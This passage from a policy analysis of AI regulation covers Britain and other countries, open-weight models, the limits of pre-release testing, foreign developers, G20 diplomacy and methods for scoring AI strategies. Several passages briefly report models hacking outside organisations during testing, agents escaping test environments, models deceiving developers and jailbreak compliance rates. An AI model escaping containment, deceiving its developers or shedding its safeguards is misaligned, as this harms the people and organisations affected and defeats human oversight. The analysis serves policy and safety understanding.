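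The same committee still counted access to models as a gap on 18 November, a month after ministers had tabled the clause. Even if the clause becomes law as drafted, AISI's access will remain voluntary until the secondary legislation is in force. It may remain voluntary after that, depending on which body ministers choose to run the tests.

### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

The withdrawal of Fable 5 worked because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Customers sent questions and received answers but never had the model itself, so they could not keep using it after Anthropic switched it off.

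If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, thousands of people in dozens of countries could have downloaded and copied them before the order of 12 June. The government could still have made Anthropic take down the original page and barred American firms from hosting the model. That would have slowed its spread among law-abiding users, but criminals and hostile states would have kept their copies. The AI Office's power to order a recall has the same limit, because a developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

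Safeguards are also weaker on a downloaded model, because it comes without the developer's filters and anyone can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. Testers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards. Good safeguards count for more on a hosted model, because the developer can keep improving them and close the accounts of people who abuse the model.

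The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the problem to grow. Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, and their low price and easy access will probably speed up adoption around the world, including in Britain. This openness has benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to a foreign company, and independent researchers can study it closely. Most models pose almost no danger, so these benefits easily outweigh the risk.

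For the few models near a dangerous level of ability, it makes sense to focus effort before release, since little will work afterwards. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, then publish the weights some months later if no serious misuse had emerged. The delay would inconvenience users little and give a government time to act while the model could still be withdrawn. But this requires some authority over the developer, and neither the British clause nor a voluntary American framework provides much authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou.

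### Why a clean result does not prove that a model is safe

Tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe. If a model helps a tester break into a well-protected computer, the danger is real, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way, gave the model poor tools or stopped too soon.

The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a certain attack works once in every 1,000 tries, and testers try it 200 times before the launch. The chance that they never see it succeed is

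0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The testers would most likely report that the model cannot carry out the attack. After release, a criminal group runs it 5,000 times on rented computers. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or more than 99%.

The testers and the attackers used the same model, but the attackers were more patient and needed only one success. Testers can only partly solve this problem by studying how close failed attempts came to succeeding, or by estimating how the success rate rises with better tools, because users worldwide will always make more attempts than a government laboratory can.

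The model on sale may also differ from the one that officials tested. Developers keep updating their models, and customers connect them to tools that testers didn't anticipate. A model that could only describe a cyberattack when it was tested may be able to carry one out once someone gives it a browser and stolen passwords. Testers also find mainly what they look for. The American benchmark measures hacking, so it could miss a model that gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon.

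Testing is still useful. A failed test gives officials a solid reason to delay a release, and a pass at least rules out the dangers that are easiest to find. But a government should treat a pass as permission to proceed with care. It needs reports of incidents after release and a way to reconsider its decision when they arrive.

Pre-release testing can also come too late to prevent harm. In several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, models hacked outside organisations during testing. Testing a model's hacking ability requires a realistic target, and models could reach the real internet from some of the practice environments. A government that gains the right to test such models will have to contain them at least as well as their developers do, and so far developers have contained them poorly.

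## Dealing with models made abroad

A British or Canadian regulator that wants to test a leading model, or to find out why an agent broke into a computer system, usually needs the cooperation of a company in the United States or China. Few governments can avoid this by building their own models. According to Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, only those two countries are trying to dominate frontier AI, and supplying all its own AI is unrealistic even for Britain, which ranks fourth in the world for AI capacity. Smaller national projects, such as Switzerland's open model Apertus, give a country expertise and a fallback, but many of its businesses will still want the strongest models. National rules therefore have to apply to foreign developers or to the domestic firms that use their models.

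### Ways to reach a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign AI systems if people use their output in the EU, so a recruiter in New York who uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Milan has to comply. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

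These duties work best on companies with staff, assets or large customers in the country. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a facial recognition tool from photographs on the internet, had no European office. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities fined it €20 million each, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. Clearview disputed that European law applied to it, and in 2025 the campaign group noyb complained that it was still ignoring the authorities. OpenAI and Google would find it harder to ignore them because they have staff and large customers in Europe.

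A local representative gives officials someone to contact. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint one before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks its duties, the representative must resign and tell the Office why. South Korea requires companies with no Korean address to appoint a representative if they have at least 1 trillion won (about $670 million) in revenue, 10 billion won in AI service revenue, or a million Korean users on an average day. But a representative cannot make a developer comply, and a company that fails to appoint one in South Korea risks only a small fine.

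Governments can also set conditions as customers. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, about two weeks after the Chinese company released its R1 model. Such conditions require no authority over the developer, but they have little influence on a company that doesn't want government contracts.

Duties on deployers, such as banks and hospitals, are the easiest to enforce because the deployers are in the country. But they often cannot examine or correct the model. A regulator could partly solve this by forbidding banks to use a model for lending unless its developer has supplied certain test results. If enough banks needed the same results, the developer would have a commercial reason to produce them.

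Agreements between testing institutes do not bind companies, but they let countries share scarce expertise. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and exchange staff, and an international network of institutes from nine countries and the EU first met that November. Such cooperation depends on the government of the country where the developers are based. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from British testers, an official told Politico that this had been American policy for "every new frontier model", as Stan reported.

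### A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Suppose a British insurer runs a copy on its own computers to sort claims, while some of its staff use DeepSeek's chatbot app on their phones.

| Means | DeepSeek's app | The insurer's copy of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties tied to the home market | Officials can demand changes or have the app blocked | Little effect, since DeepSeek cannot alter or recall the copy |
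| Local representative | Can answer questions about the service | Can pass on information about the model, if the law requires a representative |
| Procurement conditions | Departments can ban the app | Departments can refuse suppliers that use R1 |
| Duties on deployers | Apply to the insurer's use | Apply to the insurer's use |
| Work by testing institutes | Testers can use the public service | Testers can download and examine the same model |

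A government can put pressure on an app's operator, as South Korea did with DeepSeek. The company withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, and the app returned in April after the company made changes. The app also faces bans in German app stores over data protection, according to Chatham House. Neither country's action affected copies of the model's weights.

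The EU's representative rule would probably not help with R1 either. Article 54 exempts open-source models without systemic risk. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose main training run used much less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Open weights make independent testing easier. America's CAISI could evaluate DeepSeek's models without the company's help, and in September 2025 it reported that the most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Because CAISI has a mandate to look for faults in Chinese models, it would be useful for another country's institute to repeat the tests, which it could also do without asking DeepSeek. Britain's financial regulators could then tell insurers which extra filters they expect. Testing combined with duties on deployers works quite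 well for insurers, but it would not restrain a criminal who downloaded the same model.

### Whether strict countries lose access

Ministers who fear losing access to new models can cite precedents. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Meta went further in April 2025, when it released the open-weight model Llama 4 under a licence that gives companies based in the EU no right to use it. Meta had begun withholding similar models the year before, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

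Both disputes were mainly about personal data, which European law protected long before the AI Act, so they are weak evidence of how safety duties affect frontier developers. Italy also got ChatGPT back with better privacy information. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures for delayed and withheld releases are slightly higher for the EU than for Britain. This suggests that stricter rules may delay or prevent some releases, but not that developers abandon a large market.

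The most serious interruption so far came from the American government's export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. As Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the controls would have applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for everyone. The government then let more than 100 American companies and agencies use the related Mythos model before it lifted the controls. Customers abroad lost Fable 5 regardless of their own laws, both in Britain, which had no frontier law, and in the EU, which had one.

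In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the withdrawal. Light regulation would not have protected their countries. It would have been more useful to ensure that hospitals and other essential services could switch models at short notice.

### Trade pressure and the Tech Prosperity Deal

A government may also fear tariffs. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. They agreed to work together on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought this phrase could influence British law. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, including £22 billion from Microsoft. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment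 Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* warned at the time that trying to attract these companies might weaken Britain's power to regulate them.

The United States suspended its Tech Prosperity Deal with Britain within months. An industry representative quoted in ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* attributed the suspension to a lack of progress on wider trade issues. Talks were due to resume in January 2026. BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* describes it as a realistic possibility that Britain would make targeted concessions on regulatory cooperation while keeping its Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces earn from British users.

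Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure American officials that he would not target their technology companies, according to *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (PoliticsHome, 2026). The Trump administration had threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes and called the threat "not a bluff". In August Britain signalled that it would reconsider its digital services tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). By October Britain and the US were still stuck on the tax and on online safety rules, and companies had abandoned some of the promised investments, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

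The pressure is real, but none of the disputes Kirkwood lists is about testing frontier models or reporting their failures. A British frontier law could still become a target. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations that his government judged to discriminate against American firms, and most of the companies covered by such a law would be American. Ministers could reduce this risk by starting with duties those companies already have at home. For example, California requires incident reports, so it would be hard to call much the same requirement in Britain discriminatory.

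### From Bletchley to Chapel Hill

A country is less exposed to lost access and tariffs if others adopt the same rules at the same time. Governments have been trying to agree on AI since the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories, which included the United States and China, agreed on the problem but did not commit to any particular rule.

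At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made voluntary commitments, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out by the next summit which levels of risk would be too severe without safeguards. China did not sign. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government wanted more on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

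At the India summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. As more governments signed the summit declarations, the texts contained less about dangerous models.

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, under the American presidency of the group. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports the US Commerce Secretary as saying that all 20 members agreed to the ministers' statement. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Their "Carolina Principles" favour applying existing sector rules where appropriate and limiting new regulation to novel problems that those rules cannot address. The ministers also wanted governments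 to avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. The statement does not mention frontier AI or loss of control.

However, it does leave room for a stricter approach. An agent that escapes its developer's test environment is a good example of a new problem that sector rules cannot address, and the ministers allowed for "engagement in international discussions". China already wants a different forum for some of those discussions. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI standards and defended open-source development, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

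### The Manchester Compact

Burnham announced in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, presenting the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published the four "guardrails" of the proposed Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
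- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the hardest to turn into a rule. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to Burnham the day before, saying there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. A strict version would therefore rule out every advanced model, so negotiators would have to decide what a developer must do while the problem remains unsolved. Disclosure is much easier, because the EU and several American states already require incident reports and governments could start by agreeing on a common form. For independent checks,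 governments will need to agree on who may examine an unreleased model, and in which country. The fourth guardrail is so broad that almost any government could claim to meet it already.

Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries, and the institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, refers to a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles to agreement. A coalition without the United States and China would lack direct authority over most leading developers. But if Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada all required the same safety evidence, a developer would lose far more by staying out of all those markets than by staying out of Britain alone.

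### Agreeing first or legislating first

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants international agreement before a dedicated AI law. Common rules would spare developers from preparing different evidence for each country and make it harder for Washington to single out one partner for tariffs. Some measures also make little sense in one country alone. For example, Burnham is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, but a British limit on such research would achieve little if laboratories elsewhere continued it.

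The case for legislating first is that Britain would still need its own law after an international agreement, because a G20 declaration cannot give regulators the power to fine companies or get access to models. The summits also give little reason to expect a quick result. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, and two and a half years later a Commons committee still listed the lack of thresholds as the first gap in British policy. The EU, South Korea and three American states did not wait for a global agreement before legislating. The Chapel Hill ministers asked each country to develop its own policies, so their words on sovereignty do not support waiting either.

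Whether Britain should legislate before or after reaching an international agreement depends on the measure. It can require incident reports and protect whistleblowers without other countries' consent. It has good reason to seek partners before it requires approval for each release or limits how developers train their models. Parliament could pass all these measures in one act and delay the approval requirement and training limits until a set number of other countries had adopted equivalent rules. British negotiators would then have a law to show their partners, and developers would know in advance what an agreement would require of them.

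## Judging and comparing strategies

If part of a British AI law takes effect only after other countries have adopted equivalent rules, somebody has to decide which foreign rules are equivalent. The titles of laws and strategies aren't enough to decide this. South Korea and Japan passed national AI laws within six months of each other, but only the Korean law lets the government fine a company. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes testing in partnership with developers. Someone who read only that document would not have expected the government to force two models off the market 11 months later.

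### Listing the instruments before scoring them

In August 2026, Prabhakar and colleagues published a method for judging a country's whole policy portfolio instead of its best-known document. The evaluator first declares a cutoff date and a level of government, then lists every official instrument adopted by that date, with its legal status. The evaluator completes this list before scoring anything, so that they can't look for a more flattering document after seeing a weak result. When a government changes its rules, the evaluator scores the new portfolio separately and keeps the old result.

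The choice of which level of government to assess matters most for the United States. The method leaves out state law unless the evaluator declares a wider scope, so a standard assessment would omit the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would describe federal policy fairly but mislead anyone who wanted to know what the law requires of an American developer.

Every score must cite the provision that supports it. An evaluator following this rule would find that no article of Japan's AI Promotion Act mentions the power of public disclosure that Prabhakar and colleagues attribute to it.

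The evaluator then chooses one of five "anchors", or descriptions, for each question:

| Score | Anchor | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | A proper search turned up no relevant provision |
| 2 | Minimal or vague | The government acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitment |
| 3 | Basic or partial | A concrete provision with gaps in its scope, authority or detail |
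| 4 | Substantial or clear | Clear provisions that cover the main points and explain how they work |
| 5 | Comprehensive or specified | Detailed provisions that also name who acts, by what procedure and, where relevant, with what review |

The right score is the highest one whose whole description fits, so a single impressive detail can't earn a 5.

Prabhakar and colleagues assess legal force with a separate question because even detailed guidance may not be binding. As examples, they give the EU and South Korea 5 for legal force and Singapore 2, counting only the main AI-specific instruments. They have not yet scored any country's complete portfolio and describe doing so as the next task. The paper's appendices contain background tables, summaries of each country's instruments and the full set of questions.

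If evaluators can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because a document is secret or nobody can translate it reliably, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, if a criterion has three questions and an evaluator scores two of them 2 and 4 but cannot score the third, the average is 3. Scoring the third question as 1 would lower the average to 2.3, penalizing the country for the evaluator's lack of information.

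As a side effect, the rule lets a government avoid a low score by publishing nothing. The Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing frontier models would probably be unscorable on many questions. An assessment therefore has to report the share of questions that received a score, and a reader should look at that share before the average.

### What an average hides

The method has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and economic and social benefit. Each category counts for a fifth of the total. Suppose a country scores 2 for safety, 3 for feasibility, 3 for scope, 4 for rights and 4 for benefit. Its average is

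(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.2.

A second country that scores 4 for safety and 3 in every other category also averages 3.2, although anyone worried about dangerous models would much prefer its policy. An evaluator could make safety count for 40% and each other category for 15%, which would lower the first country's score to 2.9 and raise the second's to 3.4. The method allows this if the evaluator announces and justifies the weights before scoring and also reports the standard result.

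Individual provisions almost disappear in the total. The question about advanced AI is one of three in its criterion, which is one of five in the safety category, so its weight is

1/5 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/75, or about 1.3%.

A government that moved from no provision on advanced AI to a fully specified one would gain four points on that question and about 0.05 on its total. A serious frontier law would also raise other scores, such as those for audits and enforcement. But a country could offset the lack of such a law in its total with a good skills programme and generous research funding. For this reason, Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results. They also want several people to score each portfolio independently and to publish how closely their scores agreed before they discussed them. Until someone has done that, a gap of 0.1 between two countries means very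 little.

### Britain, South Korea and Japan on advanced AI

The question about advanced AI is whether a country's safety standards cover the risks of such systems, whatever the government calls them. A country scores 2 if it recognises the risks but sets no concrete standard, 3 if a concrete standard covers some of them, and 4 if clear standards cover the main risks and state when they apply.

The scores below illustrate the method and are not its authors' findings. They use a cutoff of 5 December 2026 and a deliberately short list of instruments.

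| Country | Instruments counted | Advanced-AI risks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | White Paper of 2023, consultation response of 2024, AISI's mandate | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act and its decree | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act and second AI Basic Plan | 2 | 2 or 3 |

British ministers have described the dangers of highly capable models at length, and AISI tests such models, but none of the British documents sets a standard that a developer's model must meet. The same problem recurs across the Commons committee's ten gaps. The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill doesn't count until it becomes law. White papers are among the method's examples of the lowest score for legal force.

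South Korea does better because it has binding safety duties and its decree states when they apply. It scores below 4 because those duties are general and the decree's wording can be interpreted in different ways. Official guidance that named the main dangers and the tests for them could raise the score.

Japan's plan sets no standard for frontier models, so Japan gets the same score as Britain for December. If parliament passes the bill that the government outlined in November, Japan could catch up with South Korea or overtake it within months, but that would not make the December score wrong.

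The scores for legal force are uncertain because the scale combines a law's formal status with the strength of its penalties, even though the method already has a separate question about penalties. A 5 requires a statute with "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties". South Korea's fines are small and on hold, so a strict evaluator would give it a 4. Japan's Act is a statute with no penalties, which fits none of the descriptions well. Using one question for formal status and another for penalties, with no overlap, would remove most of the doubt.

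Which instruments an evaluator counts matters just as much. Britain has a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, and two Japanese ministries published AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. An evaluator who included these could argue that each is a concrete standard covering some of the risks, and give both countries a 3. South Korea would then be level with them on content and ahead only on legal force.

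### What 74 strategies have in common

Scoring a full portfolio is slow, so most comparisons use a single type of document in order to cover more countries. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and listed the goals, approaches and principles that recurred in them. They then marked each one as present or absent in each strategy and copied the passage that justified the mark.

Almost all the strategies support research and ethical use, while fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Their goals vary more. Fifty-nine aim to make their country a leader in AI, but only 23 mention human rights and 15 mention national security. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments agree much more on ethical language than on commitments to put it into practice, and warn of "ethics washing".

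The method supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It counts an item as present whether a government gave it a sentence or a chapter, so it can show that ethical language is standard but not how seriously any government takes it. A country may also make its commitments outside its strategy. An EU member state, for example, has little reason to promise AI legislation in its strategy when the AI Act already applies.

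By the study's yearly counts, 51 of the 74 strategies also date from 2022 or earlier, so the low figure for regulation largely reflects what governments thought before ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to the public. The study's list of items includes nothing on frontier or general-purpose AI, so it can't show how many strategies single them out. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding AI safety frameworks, computing power and control over data to the list in future.

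They excluded strategies that were not in English or that they couldn't obtain. They report 11 exclusions for language, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in another language. Either way, the missing countries are not a random sample. Six of the 20 are Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Argentina, Chile and Colombia, so the results represent that region less well than Europe or Africa.

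### Four clusters instead of three blocs

Commentators often sort countries into followers of an American, a European or a Chinese model. In May 2026, Antoine and Chalmers tested this idea in *How countries write their AI futures*, using the latest strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped the countries with the most similar scores.

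| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, South Korea, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, Japan, India, Singapore, Estonia, Greece |
| Low-salience (little on any theme) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

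The analysis sorts countries into four clusters that don't match the EU, Chinese and American blocs. EU members are spread over all four, China's cluster includes Japan and India, and the American cluster includes Bangladesh. Britain, South Korea and Japan are each in a different cluster.

Antoine and Chalmers argue that reading the strategies is a more reliable way to compare countries than the three-model story, including for anticipating regulation. Their argument is convincing for what governments say they want from AI, but much less so for regulation. France and Italy are in different clusters, yet a developer that sells a model in both countries has the same duties in each under the AI Act. The Act isn't among the texts because it is a law rather than a national strategy. Safety isn't one of the eight themes either, so a country could adopt a strict frontier policy without moving far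 on the map.

A country's place also depends on which document represents it. The United States is in the growth cluster because of its 2025 Action Plan. Antoine and Chalmers note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it elsewhere. They see such movement as part of their point, since governments write policy texts for particular purposes at particular moments. Canada also has a new strategy, which the OECD's catalogue of AI policies dates to June 2026, a month after the analysis. Japan replaced its plan in July.

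An older analysis shows how much ratings depend on the choice of questions. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries high, medium or low on six attributes, such as how they handle data and decisions made by algorithms. It rated the United States high on all six and Canada low on all six. "High" meant roughly that a strategy mentioned every component the researchers looked for. Canada probably rated low because its first strategy was a programme for research and talent, and the ratings are poor evidence that it governed AI badly.

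Britain and Belgium had identical profiles in the Brookings analysis and are also in the same cluster in the later analysis. Sweden and the United Arab Emirates had identical profiles too, but the later analysis places them in different clusters.

Someone judging a single strategy may learn more by asking whether its parts fit together. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) compares the goals of 15 to 20 strategies with their methods for anticipating change and the instruments meant to achieve those goals. A strategy that promises to control the risks of frontier AI but funds only training courses would do badly on such a test, even if it mentioned safety often.

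### Counting documents on frontier AI

There seems to be no published count of national strategies that single out frontier or general-purpose AI. The nearest substitute is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers governance documents of all kinds. It found that most documents refer broadly to AI systems or models, and noted a lack of emphasis on frontier systems.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to check about 1,000 documents for ten technical terms, but the results are weak evidence about national strategies. Most of the documents are American, the majority of them federal, and many are only proposals. The researchers also warn that the model tends to count a document as covering a subject when it merely contains governance language. An earlier pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five language models with six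 human reviewers, but on only six documents.

The same project has a better way to handle passing mentions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the project's results, explains that a document has good coverage of a risk only if it describes the risk clearly and specifically in more than one sentence. Applying that rule to the 23 strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's collection that date from 2023 or later would take a modest amount of work and would produce the missing count, at least for strategies in English.

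Scoring documents one at a time can also make policy look emptier than it is. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a 2026 forum post, rates 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score is 0.64. The post also groups the risks into eight areas, and only 2% of the scores for those areas reach 3, almost all of them for the EU's AI Act and its law on online services.

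The scarcity of enforcement is a real finding, and it fits what CSIS found about the overlap between frontier frameworks. The low average is harder to interpret. Suppose a country has five laws, each of which deals with a different risk and enforces its rules fully. Each law scores 3 on its own risk and 0 on the other four, so the average is

(5 × 3) / 25 = 0.6.

The country would look almost as bad as the forum post's sample, even though it had an enforceable law for every risk. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend scoring the five laws as one portfolio, which would give the country full marks.

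The post is more persuasive when it compares documents on the same subject. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scores 2.3 on keeping AI under control, against 1.3 for the AI Act. But Anthropic's policy barely mentions economic risks such as the concentration of the AI market. Companies have written in the most detail about dangers they already test for, so a government that copied their frameworks would have the same gaps.

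### Enforcement, compliance and harm

Comparing texts doesn't show whether inspectors enforce a law or ignore it. It also tends to underrate countries where officials get results through informal pressure, which leaves little written record. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge both problems and claim only to measure what a policy provides and how ready a government is to carry it out.

**Enforcement** is the easiest of the three to check, since regulators could publish how many investigations they opened, how long these took and what they led to. Very little of this data is available for advanced AI so far, because enforcement has barely begun in the EU and South Korea, and China keeps its filing results secret.

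Some international indices cover more than official texts. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and includes evidence on implementation and civil society's work. The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments, but it measures how well each could use AI for public benefit. A country can score well on it with good data and a strong technology industry, even though neither restrains AI developers.

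**Compliance** is harder to measure because companies hold most of the evidence. The studies of the White House commitments and of Australian businesses both found a wide gap between what companies promised or believed and what they did. But both studies concern voluntary measures, and companies may treat a binding duty differently, particularly one backed by a large fine.

Harm matters most in judging a strategy, but reported incidents can be a misleading measure of it. Suppose 40 serious incidents happen in a year and companies report 10 of them. The government then makes reporting compulsory, and the next year companies report 24 of 30 incidents. The official figure has more than doubled, although the true number has fallen by a quarter. A country with no reporting duty might record no incidents and look like the safest of the countries compared.

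Models are also used across borders. If California's law makes a developer more careful, users in Britain benefit too, and a study comparing harm in the two places would find no effect from the law. Researchers could more easily measure the effect of rules for a particular use, such as hiring. Once the EU's duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027, researchers should be able to compare how these tools treat men and women before and after that date, in the EU and elsewhere. This comparison would also fail if suppliers improved the same product for all their customers at once.

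For the most capable models, such statistics may never be available, because there are few developers and disasters are rare. Researchers would have to study near misses instead, such as agents that escape a test or models that deceive their developers. They could compare how often these happen at companies with different duties, but only if the companies have to report them in the same way.
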